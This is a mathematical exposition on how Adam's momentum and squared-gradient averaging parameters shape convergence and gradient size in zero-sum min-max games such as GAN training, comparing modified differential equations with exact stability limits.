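dyᵢ/dt =  { g′ᵢ + (h/2) M′ᵢ ∂N/∂yᵢ } / √(g′ᵢ² + ε)

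N  = ‖∇x f‖₁,ε − ‖∇y f‖₁,ε
Mⱼ = K(β, ρ) + (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) · ε/(gⱼ² + ε)
```

and M′ᵢ is the same formula with g′ᵢ.

### What the terms do

Without the correction, each parameter moves at a speed close to 1 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, as long as the gradient's magnitude is well above √ε. The momentum parameters appear only in the correction, through M, which multiplies h.

When every gradient is much larger than √ε, Mⱼ is close to K for all parameters. Both players then follow one modified function, f + (h/2)·K·(‖∇x f‖₁ − ‖∇y f‖₁). This is GDA's modified function with sums of absolute values in place of squared lengths and K in place of a positive constant. At the usual settings ρ is larger than β, which makes K negative, so each player tends to enlarge its own gradient and shrink its opponent's, the reverse of the drift in GDA.

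When every gradient is much smaller than √ε, the ρ part of K cancels. What remains is GDA with momentum, with the modified function

```
f + (h r / 4√ε) ( ‖∇x f‖² − ‖∇y f‖² )
```

and an overall speed of 1/√ε. At β = 0, where r = 1, this is exactly Rosca and colleagues' result with step size h/√ε. So as Adam-DA approaches an equilibrium, the correction changes from one with a negative coefficient to one with a positive coefficient.

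Between the two extremes, Mⱼ differs from one parameter to the next. Suppose the discriminator's gradients are large and the generator's are tiny. The correction's coefficient is then near K for the discriminator and near r for the generator, and these can have opposite signs. The two players no longer follow a common function, although the original game was zero-sum.

### How closely the equation tracks Adam-DA

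Feng and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a single step, assuming that f has bounded derivatives up to fourth order. Start one step of Adam-DA and the equation at the same point. After a time h they differ by at most a constant times h³, provided that the algorithm has already run for

```
max { 2 log h / log |β| ,  2 log h / log ρ }   steps
```

By then |β|ⁿ and ρⁿ are both below h², so the start-up terms are of order h. They multiply h² in each step, so their effect is of order h³.

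How long this takes depends almost entirely on ρ. At h = 2×10⁻⁴, the learning rate in Feng and colleagues' GAN experiments, the wait is about 160 steps for β = 0.9 and about 17,000 for ρ = 0.999. The practical delay is shorter, because the average age in v comes within ten per cent of its final value of 999 after about 3,600 steps. Before that, the coefficient is much weaker than K suggests. With β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, its value after 100 steps is about −80, compared with −1980 in the long run. (In Feng and colleagues' own lemma, the start-up terms lack a factor of 2 that the algebra gives. This makes no difference once they have decayed.)

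A bound on one step does not directly bound the error over a whole run. If the errors simply add up over a fixed span of time, an error of order h³ per step becomes one of order h² overall, which is the bound Cattaneo and colleagues prove for minimisation. The constants in both bounds depend on ε. Where a gradient changes sign, g/√(g² + ε) moves from −1 to 1 over a range of about √ε, so a smaller ε makes the change more abrupt. In a rotating game, gradients change sign twice per turn, so Adam-DA passes through this region repeatedly.

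Rotation also limits how long Adam's memory can be before the equation becomes inaccurate. On xy, when ε is negligible, the uncorrected Adam flow moves along a diamond |x| + |y| = c, and one turn takes time 4c. At h = 2×10⁻⁴ and c = 1, a turn takes 20,000 steps, so the average age of the squared gradients in v, 999 steps, is about five per cent of a turn. At c = 0.05, a turn takes only 1,000 steps. The average in v then extends over a whole turn, so expanding old gradients around the present point no longer makes sense.

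### Comparison with the sign flow

Dropping the correction leaves the sign flow, which Feng and colleagues call SignGDA-flow. Its error per step is of order h². The minimisation version goes back to *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Ma, Wu and E, 2020). They proved that Adam approaches this flow as the learning rate goes to zero with β and ρ fixed, and used it to explain why the loss falls so fast early in training. The flow cannot explain the oscillations and spikes they saw later in training, which depend on β and ρ.

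In the game xy, the sign flow fails in the same way as the plain GDA flow. It keeps √(x² + ε) + √(y² + ε) constant, so it predicts closed curves for every β and ρ.

Feng and colleagues compared the two equations with Adam-DA on three games from *SDEs for Minimax Optimization* (Monzio Compagnoni, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024). Each player controls one number in these games. In the first game, φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

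| Game | β | ρ | ε | h | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y) | 0 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.007 | −2 |
| xy − (1/10)(y²/2 − y⁴/4) | −0.3 | 0.9 | 10⁻³ | 0.002 | −18.5 |
| x²/10 − y²/10 + sin(x)cos(y) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.005 | −1.1 |

All the plotted paths started at (0.6, 0.6). The corrected equation stayed close to Adam-DA in each game, while in the second and third games the sign flow either diverged or approached a different equilibrium. Feng and colleagues also measured the distance from Adam-DA over time, averaged over 30 random starting points, and the corrected equation was again closer. Further runs from (0.3, −0.3) with other values of β and ρ are consistent with this, including one with β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, where K is positive.

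In the second game, the sign flow goes past y = 1, where the quartic term pushes y further out, so |x| + |y| grows by about 0.16 in the first half-turn. A rough integration of the small correction gives an inward push of about 0.24 per half-turn, enough to turn the outward spiral into an inward one.

These tests support the algebra, but they are much easier than real training. Each has only two parameters, and ρ never exceeds 0.9, so the memory is short. The correction is also small, because the factor h|K|/2 is at most 0.02 in the three games, compared with about 0.2 at h = 2×10⁻⁴, β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999. The closest check on a neural network comes from minimisation. Cattaneo and colleagues trained a network of about 10⁵ parameters on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, with β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, and Adam's weights stayed close to their theory's predictions over 100 epochs.

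### Other ways to take the limit

Feng and colleagues chose to hold β and ρ fixed as h shrinks, which is why momentum appears only in the correction. At β = 0.9, the average in m covers about ten steps whatever the value of h. The time those steps span goes to zero with h, so in the limit Adam has no memory of past gradients.

Ma and colleagues also study a limit in which the memory survives. They set β = 1 − bh and ρ = 1 − ah, with a and b constant, so that both parameters approach 1 as h shrinks. The averages then cover a fixed span of time, and for one loss Adam approaches three coupled equations, written here without the bias correction:

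```
dm/dt = b (∇f − m)
dv/dt = a ((∇f)² − v)
dx/dt = −m / (√v + ε)
```

Eliminating m gives a second-order equation for x, in which x has inertia like a moving mass. A game needs a second set of equations for y, with the sign of the last line reversed.

The coupled equations do not require gradients to change slowly compared with the memory. This is an advantage at ρ = 0.999, because with h = 2×10⁻⁴ the memory of v lasts 0.2 units of time, while the memory of m lasts 0.002. Neglecting the memory is therefore much more reasonable for m than for v.

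Feng, Fujii and colleagues avoid second-order equations in their study of momentum without Adam's denominator, for two reasons. Such equations tie β to the step size, which makes it hard to study their effects separately. They also require β to be positive, which excludes negative momentum, and games give a reason to study it.

When the memory is short, the coupled equations reduce to a first-order equation with a correction term. If ε is negligible, the coefficient of this term is 2/(1−β) − 2/(1−ρ), which is exactly K. Near an equilibrium, the coefficient is 2/(1−β) instead of the correct value, r. The error hardly matters at β = 0.9, where the coefficient is 20 instead of 19, but the coefficient is 2 instead of 1 at β = 0, and 1.33 instead of 0.33 at β = −0.5. So the coupled equations are least accurate at small and negative β, where the reversal matters most.

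Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) point out in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* that moving to second order does not by itself make the equation more accurate. They also show that, on one loss and with a small enough step size, heavy-ball momentum eventually behaves exactly like plain gradient descent on a modified loss. But the successive corrections to that loss grow with powers of 1/(1−β), so an equation that leaves out the memory and keeps only one correction term is a good description only when the memory is short.

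For a quadratic loss, the series of corrections converges when the step size times the largest curvature is below (1 − √β)². At β = 0.9 this limit is about 0.0026, while momentum itself remains stable up to 3.8. Above 0.0026 the iterates overshoot the minimum and oscillate, which solutions of a first-order equation in one variable cannot do. Adam should have a similar problem with ρ, whose memory is usually much longer than that of β, although this analysis does not include Adam's denominator.

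### Adding mini-batch noise

All the equations so far assume exact gradients. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues instead model the noise from mini-batches with stochastic differential equations, which add a random term to the flow. For stochastic GDA, their equation is

```
dz = F(z) dt + √( h Σ(z) ) dW
```

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise and W is a continuous random walk. The equation matches the algorithm in distribution rather than path by path. The average of any suitable quantity, such as the squared distance from the equilibrium, differs between the two by at most a constant times h.

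The stochastic equation includes the noise but omits the outward drift. On xy with noise of constant size, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium in stochastic GDA grows at the rate h(x² + y² + tr Σ) per unit of time, where tr Σ is the total variance. The stochastic equation gives only h·tr Σ. The missing term, h(x² + y²), comes from the outward spiral and is of the same order in h as the term the equation keeps. Without noise, the equation's solutions are closed circles.

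Their equation for the extragradient method does include a drift correction. This method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them for the real step from the original point. If the trial step has a size s of order √h, the players follow

```
f + (s/2) ( ‖∇y f‖² − ‖∇x f‖² )
```

The signs are opposite to those for GDA, so the path on xy spirals inward if s is small. Adam's correction also has these signs when K is negative and the gradients are large. The trial step also adds noise that depends on the curvature of f.

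The paper does not cover Adam. Cattaneo and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2022), who derive stochastic differential equations for Adam in minimisation. Those equations let β and ρ tend to 1, so they cannot describe momentum at or below zero.

Noise matters more for Adam than for GDA because it enters the denominator. If the noise in one gradient has standard deviation σ, v settles near g² + σ² and the parameter moves at an average speed of about |g|/√(g² + σ² + ε). When σ is ten times as large as g, this is about a tenth of the speed in the exact-gradient equation. Cattaneo and colleagues' theorem for one loss allows for this noise because it lets the loss change from one mini-batch to the next, but the game version of the theorem does not.

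Qin and colleagues are less concerned about noise. They treat it as an approximation error that shrinks as batches grow, and in their GAN experiments more accurate solvers improved training even with noisy gradients. But they ran most of these experiments without Adam, so the noise did not also change the size of each step. Feng and colleagues train their GANs with Adam on batches of 64. Wherever the noise exceeds the gradient, their equation overstates how fast the parameters move, even before the correction is added.

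## Why does less momentum allow larger steps near an equilibrium?

Near an equilibrium, Adam-DA behaves like GDA with momentum and a step size of h/√ε, which is simple enough to solve. Each eigenvalue −a ± ib of the GDA Jacobian J sets an upper limit on h. A larger β raises that limit when b is small and lowers it when b is large.

### The Jacobian of the Adam-DA equation

Let z be the displacement of (x, y) from the equilibrium. To first order, GDA's velocity is F(z) = Jz, and its correction for finite steps is −(h/2)JF, or −(h/2)J²z. For Adam-DA near an equilibrium, h becomes h/√ε, momentum multiplies the correction by r, and the whole motion runs at speed 1/√ε:

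```
dz/dt = (1/√ε) [ J − (h r / 2√ε) J² ] z
```

Feng and colleagues reach the same matrix by differentiating their full equation at the equilibrium. Because it is a quadratic polynomial in J, it has the same eigenvectors as J, and each eigenvalue λ of J turns into (1/√ε)[λ − (hr/2√ε)λ²]. For λ = −a + ib, the square is a² − b² − 2iab, so the real part of the new eigenvalue is

```
(1/√ε) [ −a + (h r / 2√ε)(b² − a²) ]
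```

The pair converges if this is negative for every eigenvalue. When b is at most a, it is negative at any step size. When b exceeds a, the condition is

```
h < 2√ε · a / ( r (b² − a²) )
```

Feng and colleagues prove that the smallest of these limits, over all eigenvalues with b > a, is exactly where the equation stops converging from nearby starting points. They also adopt a condition from Wang and Chizat that holds for almost every choice of coupling and ensures that a is positive for every eigenvalue.

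The step-size limit is proportional to 1/r, so it is 19 times smaller at β = 0.9 than at β = 0, and three times larger at β = −0.5. In minimisation, the limit is proportional to r.

### Old gradients and rotation

The effect of momentum reverses because m contains old gradients. Suppose the pair moves anticlockwise around the equilibrium and has reached twelve o'clock, where its velocity points left. A moment earlier, at one o'clock, its velocity pointed left and slightly up. At twelve o'clock, up is away from the equilibrium, so moving with the earlier velocity makes the pair drift outward. The older the velocity, the stronger the drift. When Adam minimises a single loss, the old gradients come from further out, where they are larger and point the same way, so they strengthen the pull towards the minimum.

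The average age of the gradients, β/(1−β), plus an extra half step for the finite step size equals r/2, the factor in the equation above, as in minimisation. In the term (hr/2√ε)(b² − a²), the b² part is the outward drift from rotation and the a² part is the extra pull from curvature. They cancel when a = b.

A negative β makes the average age negative. At β = −0.5 it is −1/3, so m approximates the velocity that the pair will have a third of a step later, which points slightly inward. As β approaches −1, the average age approaches −1/2, and this cancels the half step from the finite step size. Momentum can therefore remove almost all of the outward drift in this model, but it cannot turn the drift into a pull. (So when a = 0, as in a bilinear game, no β gives convergence.)

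### The exact limit for the algorithm

The equation is only an approximation, so Feng and colleagues also analyse Adam-DA itself. They treat one step as a map on the parameters and both players' m and v, and linearise it at the equilibrium. Since v depends on squared gradients, it drops out of the linearised updates of x and y and contributes only eigenvalues equal to ρ, which is below 1. Bias correction makes the map change from step to step, but this effect shrinks exponentially, and they prove that it cannot prevent convergence.

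The remaining calculation parallels the one for a single loss. Eliminating m gives

```
zₙ₊₁ = (1 + β) zₙ − β zₙ₋₁ + (h(1−β)/√ε) J zₙ
```

Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the solutions are combinations of powers μⁿ, where

```
μ² − ( 1 + β + h(1−β)λ/√ε ) μ + β = 0
```

The algorithm converges if both roots have magnitude below 1 for every λ. The coefficient of μ is complex, so the test used for minimisation does not apply directly. A standard result covers this case: the roots of μ² + pμ + q lie inside the unit circle exactly when |q| < 1 and |p − q·p̄| < 1 − |q|², where p̄ is the complex conjugate of p. Here q = β. Write s for h(1−β)/√ε and put λ = −a + ib. The second condition becomes

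```
| (1−β²) − s a (1−β) + i s b (1+β) |  <  1 − β²
```

Squaring both sides and cancelling (1−β²)² leaves

```
s [ a²(1−β)² + b²(1+β)² ]  <  2a (1−β)(1−β²)
```

Replacing s and dividing by (1−β)² gives the limit on the step size:

```
h < 2√ε · a r / ( a² + b² r² )
```

This is Feng and colleagues' result, rewritten in terms of r. Adam-DA converges locally exactly when h is below the smallest of these limits over all the eigenvalues of J, including those with b ≤ a.

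### Where the effect of β changes sign

With b = 0, the limit is 2r√ε/a, the minimisation rule. When br is much larger than a, the a² in the denominator is negligible and the limit is close to 2√ε·a/(b²r), so it falls as r increases instead of rising.

Between these cases the limit rises with r, peaks, and falls. The peak is at r = a/b, which corresponds to

```
β = (a − b)/(a + b),   where the limit is h < √ε / b
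```

So the β that allows the largest step is positive if a > b, zero if a = b and negative if a < b. For example, it is −0.5 when b = 3a. The pull a affects the value of this β, but the step limit at this β depends only on b.

Feng and colleagues therefore claim that a smaller β allows a wider range of steps only under two conditions. The eigenvalue that limits the step size must have b > a, and β must be above the largest value of (a−b)/(a+b) among the eigenvalues with b > a. When b is much larger than a, this threshold is close to −1, so almost every β is above it.

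In their 2019 study of negative momentum, Gidel and colleagues had already found that the effect of momentum on convergence speed depends on how a compares with b. For heavy-ball momentum with simultaneous updates, they calculated how the speed changes as β moves slightly away from zero. If b is at least a, a slightly negative β speeds up convergence over at least the upper half of the step sizes at which GDA converges. When b = 0, a small negative β does not help at any step size.

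### A worked case

The table compares the step limit from the differential equation with the exact limit for a game with strong rotation and weak pull (a = 1, b = 10, √ε = 1).

| β | r | Limit from the equation | Exact limit for Adam-DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.00106 | 0.00105 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0202 | 0.0198 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| −0.82 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
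| −0.9 | 0.053 | 0.38 | 0.082 |
| −0.99 | 0.005 | 4.0 | 0.010 |

Lowering the momentum β from 0.9 to −0.5 makes the range of stable step sizes about 50 times wider in a zero-sum game, but 57 times narrower in minimisation.

The equation is accurate for positive and mildly negative β but fails near β = −1. There, the limit it predicts grows without bound, while the exact limit peaks at 0.1 and then falls to zero. Feng and colleagues mention that the match weakens at very small β. The two formulas agree as long as br is much larger than a. At the best β, br equals a, and the equation already overestimates the limit by a factor of about two.

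At the best β and its largest step, solving for the roots gives μ = i, so the pair turns a quarter of a circle at every step. The equation assumes that the gradients change little from one step to the next, which is far from true when the pair turns this much.

Beyond the peak, a different instability limits the step size. Averaging with a negative β amplifies gradients that alternate in sign, by a factor of 1/r. The pull towards the equilibrium then overshoots and changes sign at every step, as it does in minimisation when h is too large. At β = −0.99, the exact limit on h is 0.010, almost the same as the minimisation limit 2r√ε/a.

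Feng and colleagues tested the prediction on a quadratic game in which each player has a curvature of 0.4 and the coupling is 1, with ε = 10⁻³. (The formula they print has the wrong sign on the y² term for the convex-concave game they describe.) They measured how fast runs converged across a grid of β and h. Smaller β allowed larger steps for both the equation and Adam-DA, whereas larger β allowed larger steps for Adam on the loss x² + y². In the Adam-DA grid, the range of step sizes that converge narrows again at the smallest values of β. With a = 0.4 and b = 1, the formula puts the turning point at β = −0.43, so in this game lowering β stops helping well before −1. The formula's limit on the step size is 0.0013 at β = 0.9, 0.022 at β = 0 and 0.032 at the turning point.

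### Games with several eigenvalues

A neural network has as many eigenvalues as parameters. Each eigenvalue limits the step size, and the smallest limit applies. Some eigenvalues may come from directions in which one player's loss has high curvature and the players hardly interact. For these, as in minimisation, a smaller β lowers the limit.

If the worked case also has a real eigenvalue of −100, that eigenvalue limits the step size to 2r/100. At β = 0 this is 0.02, almost the same as the limit from the rotating pair. Raising β lowers the rotating pair's limit and lowering β lowers the new one, so the best β is now about −0.003 instead of −0.82. The added eigenvalue reduces the largest stable step from 0.055 to 0.0067 at β = −0.5, and from 0.082 to 0.00105 at β = −0.9, which is no better than at β = 0.9.

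More generally, let L be the size of the largest real eigenvalue and suppose that one rotating pair sets the other limit. If L is above 2a, the two limits cross at

```
r = √(aL − a²) / b
```

and this is the best value of r. It equals 1 when L = a + b²/a, which is 101 in the worked case. With L = 10, the best β is about −0.54 and the limit is 0.06. With L = 1000, the best β is about +0.52, even though the game still has an eigenvalue with b ten times a. A strongly rotating pair is therefore not enough to make negative momentum the best choice. It also has to be the pair that limits the step size, and this depends on the highest curvature in either network.

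The differential equation cannot show this. Its limit on the step size comes only from eigenvalues with b > a. Real eigenvalues impose no limit because a smooth flow cannot overshoot a minimum. The equation's prediction that less momentum is always more stable holds for the algorithm only if there is no high curvature or the step is small enough to remain stable despite it.

### Heavy-ball momentum and small steps

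In their 2025 paper, Feng, Fujii and colleagues analysed momentum without Adam's denominator and reached a similar conclusion about stability. They also found a case in which positive momentum is better. They use the heavy-ball form:

```
zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + h F(zₙ) + β (zₙ − zₙ₋₁)
```

This is the recurrence above with h in place of h(1−β)/√ε. The exact limit follows by substitution:

```
h < 2a (1 + β) / ( a² + b² r² )
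```

For b = 0 this is 2(1 + β)/a, the known heavy-ball limit for one loss. Feng, Fujii and colleagues work with a differential equation for simultaneous updates, whose limit is

```
h < 2 (1−β)² a / ( (1+β)(b² − a²) )
```

The largest stable step size h falls as β rises, and it falls more steeply than in the averaged form of momentum, which multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β. Without that factor, the effective step for steady gradients is h/(1−β), so raising β lengthens the step as well as giving more weight to older gradients.

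The longer effective step also explains when positive momentum helps. They prove that the β that gives the fastest convergence in their equation is positive for h up to a/(2(b² − a²)), which is 0.0051 in the worked case. The 2019 analysis by Gidel and colleagues, which uses no differential equation, gives almost the same threshold. In that analysis, a slightly negative β speeds up the algorithm when h is above 0.0050, and a slightly positive β speeds it up when h is below 0.0050.

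At h = 0.001, the best β in the equation is about 0.5. The algorithm then reduces the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.14 per cent per step, compared with 0.095 per cent at β = 0. GDA without momentum reduces it by 0.18 per cent per step if h is doubled to 0.002. So positive momentum compensates for a step size that was too small, but raising the step size works better. The advantage of momentum disappears in Adam's averaged form, where β does not lengthen steady steps. If b exceeds a for every eigenvalue, the equation for Adam-DA converges faster at a smaller β for every step size h.

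The equation is also unreliable at the other extreme. When h is above 4a/(b² − a²), which is 0.04 in the worked case, the equation gives −1 as the best β, but the algorithm's actual step-size limit at that β is zero.

Feng, Fujii and colleagues tested both predictions on the heavy-ball algorithm itself, using random quadratic games. Each player had 20 or 200 parameters, and half of the curvature directions were completely flat. Smaller β let the algorithm converge at larger steps, both with 20 parameters (steps of 0.03 to 0.16) and with 200 (steps of 0.005 to 0.015). At steps between 0.003 and 0.008, the fastest run had positive momentum. These games have many eigenvalues, so they are a better test than a game with two parameters. But their curvature was random and weak compared with the coupling, so they do not cover games with one very sharp direction.

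A wider stable range can make convergence much faster when the pull is weak. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, plot a game with a = 0.01 and b close to 1. For simultaneous updates, they use β = −0.9 and h = 0.1, which earlier work recommended. GDA diverges in this game for any h above 0.02. According to the recurrence, the recommended setting reduces the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.045 per cent per step, compared with 0.005 per cent for GDA at its best step size.

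The gain has a known limit that depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, counting the coupling as part of the largest. In this game, κ is 100. The number of steps GDA needs in games of this type grows as κ². Shugart and colleagues cite a proof that negative momentum with simultaneous updates needs at least on the order of κ^1.5 steps. Their own result is that alternating updates need only on the order of κ steps.

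### The role of ε

Every limit for Adam-DA in this section is proportional to √ε and independent of ρ. Feng and colleagues point out that a large ε can therefore help local convergence, and in their test game a larger ε widened the stable range.

Near the equilibrium, h and ε matter only through the ratio h/√ε, so raising ε a hundredfold has the same effect as dividing h by ten. Farther away, a smaller h slows every parameter, while a larger ε slows mainly those whose gradients are below the new √ε.

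At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the default in PyTorch, the step-size limit is far below the step sizes used in practice. With ε inside the root, the limit in the worked case is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0 and 10⁻⁵ at the best β. The GAN step size of Feng and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻⁴, is about 20 times the limit for this game even at the best β.

The formula for the best β also applies to other games. No β allows a step above √ε/b, so Adam-DA can converge at h = 2 × 10⁻⁴ only if b is below 0.5 for every eigenvalue. PyTorch adds ε outside the square root, as Kingma and Ba do, which would lower this limit on b to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

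In a strongly rotating game, the gradients at a distance d from the equilibrium are about b·d, so they fall below √ε only within √ε/b of the equilibrium, which is 10⁻⁵ in the worked case. Outside that region, Adam still moves each parameter by roughly h per step, so if h is larger than the region, the parameters tend to jump across it instead of settling inside.

So the local theorem probably does not describe the end of ordinary GAN training. Feng and colleagues note that gradients in practice are much larger than PyTorch's ε. Mini-batch noise also changes the limits, because its standard deviation roughly replaces √ε in the denominator. A noise level of 0.01 would raise the limits a hundredfold, but would also keep the pair moving around the equilibrium.

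The formula can still be useful when h is too large for convergence. With ρ = 0.999, v changes slowly, so over a few turns Adam-DA behaves like momentum with a fixed denominator P in place of √ε. The feedback that holds Adam at the edge of stability in minimisation has a counterpart here: an outward spiral raises v, and an inward spiral lets it decay. P should therefore hover around the value at which h equals the limit:

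```
P ≈ h (a² + b² r²) / (2 a r)
```

For the worked example at h = 2 × 10⁻⁴, this gives about 0.030 at β = 0.5, 0.010 at β = 0 and 0.0036 at β = −0.5. Because P² is roughly the average squared gradient, a smaller β should leave the players with smaller gradients even though they never reach the equilibrium. These are rough estimates for a game with one rotating pair, exact gradients and equal curvature for both players.

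## How do the two averages affect gradient size away from the equilibrium?

Away from the equilibrium, gradients are usually much larger than √ε, and the path depends on ρ as well as β. Feng and colleagues argue that in an interaction-dominated game, a smaller β and a larger ρ lead Adam-DA towards regions with smaller ‖∇x f‖₁ + ‖∇y f‖₁, the reverse of their effect in minimisation with exact gradients. They do not prove this claim, which they call a thesis, but support it with a heuristic argument from their differential equation and with GAN experiments.

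### The opponent's effect on the gradients

When ε is negligible, x descends and y ascends on one modified function, f + (h/2)·K·(‖∇x f‖₁ − ‖∇y f‖₁). The added term makes x descend on ‖∇x f‖₁, the size of x's gradient, with a strength that depends on x's own curvature, ∇²xx f. It also makes y ascend on ‖∇x f‖₁, with a strength that depends on the coupling, ∇²yx f. Lowering β or raising ρ reduces K. If the coupling is much larger than the curvature, y's effect outweighs x's, so reducing K weakens the ascent and should leave ‖∇x f‖₁ smaller. By symmetry, the same holds for ‖∇y f‖₁.

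At the usual settings K is negative, so the opponent already lowers the gradient norm. A smaller β or a larger ρ strengthens that effect, and within the range where the equation holds, a more negative K is better. Feng and colleagues describe the opponent as trying to maximise the gradient norm and recommend reducing this tendency, which is easy to misread as advice to aim for K = 0. Their description fits only a positive K, which requires β to be above ρ.

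The ages of the two averages explain why the player moving towards the equilibrium takes longer steps than the one moving away. Suppose b = 1, the curvature is negligible, and x = y = 1. The gradient in x is about y and the gradient in y is about x, so x is falling towards the equilibrium and y is rising away from it. As y rises, x's gradient grows, so the old squared gradients in x's denominator are too small and x's steps are longer. Meanwhile, y's gradient is shrinking, so its denominator is too large and its steps are shorter. The players swap roles every quarter-turn, and the same reasoning then applies with x and y exchanged.

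With β = 0, ρ = 0.9 and h = 0.01, the squared gradients in v are nine steps old on average. At that point x moves inward by about 0.0109 and y moves outward by about 0.0091, so |x| + |y| falls by 0.0018 in one step. Old gradients in the numerator have the opposite effect, shortening the inward steps and lengthening the outward ones.

### A quadratic game

The argument can be checked exactly on the game f = (a/2)x² + bxy − (a/2)y². Let p = ax + by and q = bx − ay be the two gradients, s and s′ their signs, and G = |p| + |q|. As long as neither gradient changes sign, the equation for Adam-DA becomes

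```
dx/dt = −s  − (hK/2) (a s − b s′) / |p|
dy/dt =  s′ + (hK/2) (b s + a s′) / |q|
```

Differentiating |p| and |q| along this motion gives

```
d|p|/dt = −a + b ss′ + (hK/2) [ (−a² + ab ss′)/|p| + (b² + ab ss′)/|q| ]
d|q|/dt = −a − b ss′ + (hK/2) [ ( b² − ab ss′)/|p| − (a² + ab ss′)/|q| ]
```

and their sum is

```
dG/dt = −2a + (hK/2) (b² − a²) ( 1/|p| + 1/|q| )
```

The first term is the ordinary effect of the curvature. The second changes sign at a = b. When b is larger, lowering K makes the gradients shrink faster, as Feng and colleagues argue. When a is larger, lowering K slows the shrinking, as in minimisation. Near the equilibrium, r takes the place of K, and the effect of β in the differential equation also reverses at a = b.

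Feng and colleagues compare the a² and b² terms in the line for |p|. They leave out the ab·ss′ terms, which arise because a player that changes its opponent's gradient also changes its own. When b exceeds a, these terms are larger than the a² term. The ab·ss′ terms cancel in G because they only transfer gradient size from one player to the other. So the argument holds for the total, but it can be wrong about one player's gradient at any given moment.

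The sign of K also affects how small the gradients can get. Since 1/|p| + 1/|q| is at least 4/G, a positive K with b > a makes G grow whenever G is below hK(b² − a²)/a. With a = 0.1, b = 1, h = 2×10⁻⁴, β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, K is 16 and this threshold is about 0.03. When K is zero or negative, the equation gives no such threshold within the range where it is valid.

### How much β and ρ change K

The table gives K for several settings. The third column gives the rate of change of G in the same game (a = 0.1, b = 1, h = 2×10⁻⁴) when both gradients have size 0.5. The last column gives h|K|b/2, which is roughly the gradient size below which the correction outweighs the main term.

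| β, ρ | K | dG/dt | h\|K\|b/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 | 16 | −0.194 | 0.002 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | −0.200 | 0 |
| 0, 0.9 | −18 | −0.207 | 0.002 |
| 0, 0.99 | −198 | −0.278 | 0.02 |
| 0.9, 0.999 | −1980 | −0.984 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0.999 | −1998 | −0.991 | 0.2 |

K is the difference between a term in β and a term in ρ, so lowering β from 0.9 to 0 subtracts 18 from K whatever the value of ρ. At ρ = 0.9 this takes K from 0 to −18, but at ρ = 0.999 it changes K by less than one per cent. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.999 at β = 0 multiplies K by 111 and makes the gradients shrink almost five times as fast. K therefore cannot fully explain a strong effect of β on gradient size in an experiment at high ρ.

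Another explanation is feedback. Once the pair is close enough to the equilibrium to complete a turn within the memory of v, feedback should hold the denominator near the value at which h equals the stability limit. In the game in the table, this leaves gradients of about 0.019 at β = 0.9 and 0.0010 at β = 0, so β would change the final gradient size 19-fold, although it hardly changes K. On this rough picture, a large ρ brings the pair inward faster from far away, and β then determines how small the gradients can become.

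### Many parameters

The same calculation works for any zero-sum game with any number of parameters. Let gⱼ and g′ᵢ be the gradients for xⱼ and yᵢ, and define

```
uⱼ = ∂‖∇x f‖₁/∂xⱼ      cⱼ = ∂‖∇y f‖₁/∂xⱼ
u′ᵢ = ∂‖∇y f‖₁/∂yᵢ     c′ᵢ = ∂‖∇x f‖₁/∂yᵢ
```

Here u measures how strongly a parameter changes its own player's gradients, and c how strongly it changes the opponent's. Again the cross terms cancel, and the part of dG/dt that depends on K is

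```
(hK/2) [ Σⱼ (cⱼ² − uⱼ²)/|gⱼ|  +  Σᵢ (c′ᵢ² − u′ᵢ²)/|g′ᵢ| ]
```

A lower K reduces the gradients at a given point exactly when the square bracket is positive. This makes "the coupling dominates" a condition one could measure during training. It differs in two ways from Feng and colleagues' suggested test, which looks for large imaginary parts in the eigenvalues of the Jacobian along the path.

A single sharp direction can decide the sign of the bracket. Suppose a game contains a rotating pair with b = 10 and a = 1, and x has one more parameter with curvature 100 and no coupling to y. If all the gradients have similar sizes, the extra parameter contributes −10,000 to the bracket and the rotating pair about +200. A lower K then raises the gradients, even though the Jacobian still has eigenvalues −1 ± 10i. Feng and colleagues exclude such games by requiring the whole coupling block to dominate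 the curvature blocks, which is a much stronger condition than having one strongly rotating pair.

The other is the weighting by 1/|gⱼ|, which makes the parameters with the smallest gradients count most. The equation is also least reliable for these parameters.

Independent work supports the view that GANs rotate strongly. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, attribute poor convergence in GAN training to Jacobian eigenvalues with zero real part and eigenvalues with a large imaginary part. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) introduces a tool for comparing the strength of rotation and attraction around a stationary point. Both papers concern eigenvalues, so they are more directly relevant to the condition near an equilibrium than to the bracket above.

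### Small gradients, long memory and noise

The correction comes from expanding old gradients around the present point, and this expansion fails when a gradient is about to change sign. In the quadratic game, x's velocity reverses in the equation if K is negative, the correction opposes the main term, and |p| falls below (h|K|/2)·|as − bs′|. Adam with β = 0 cannot reverse this way because its numerator is the current gradient and its denominator is positive, so each step has the opposite sign to the gradient.

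In the table's game, the formula is inaccurate only for gradients below about 0.002 when K = −18. At the default β and ρ, it becomes inaccurate below 0.2, which is not far below the table's gradients of 0.5. The last two values of dG/dt are therefore rough, and the formula overstates how fast smaller gradients shrink. In a network, most individual gradients are probably far below 0.2, though the coupling for a single parameter may be small too.

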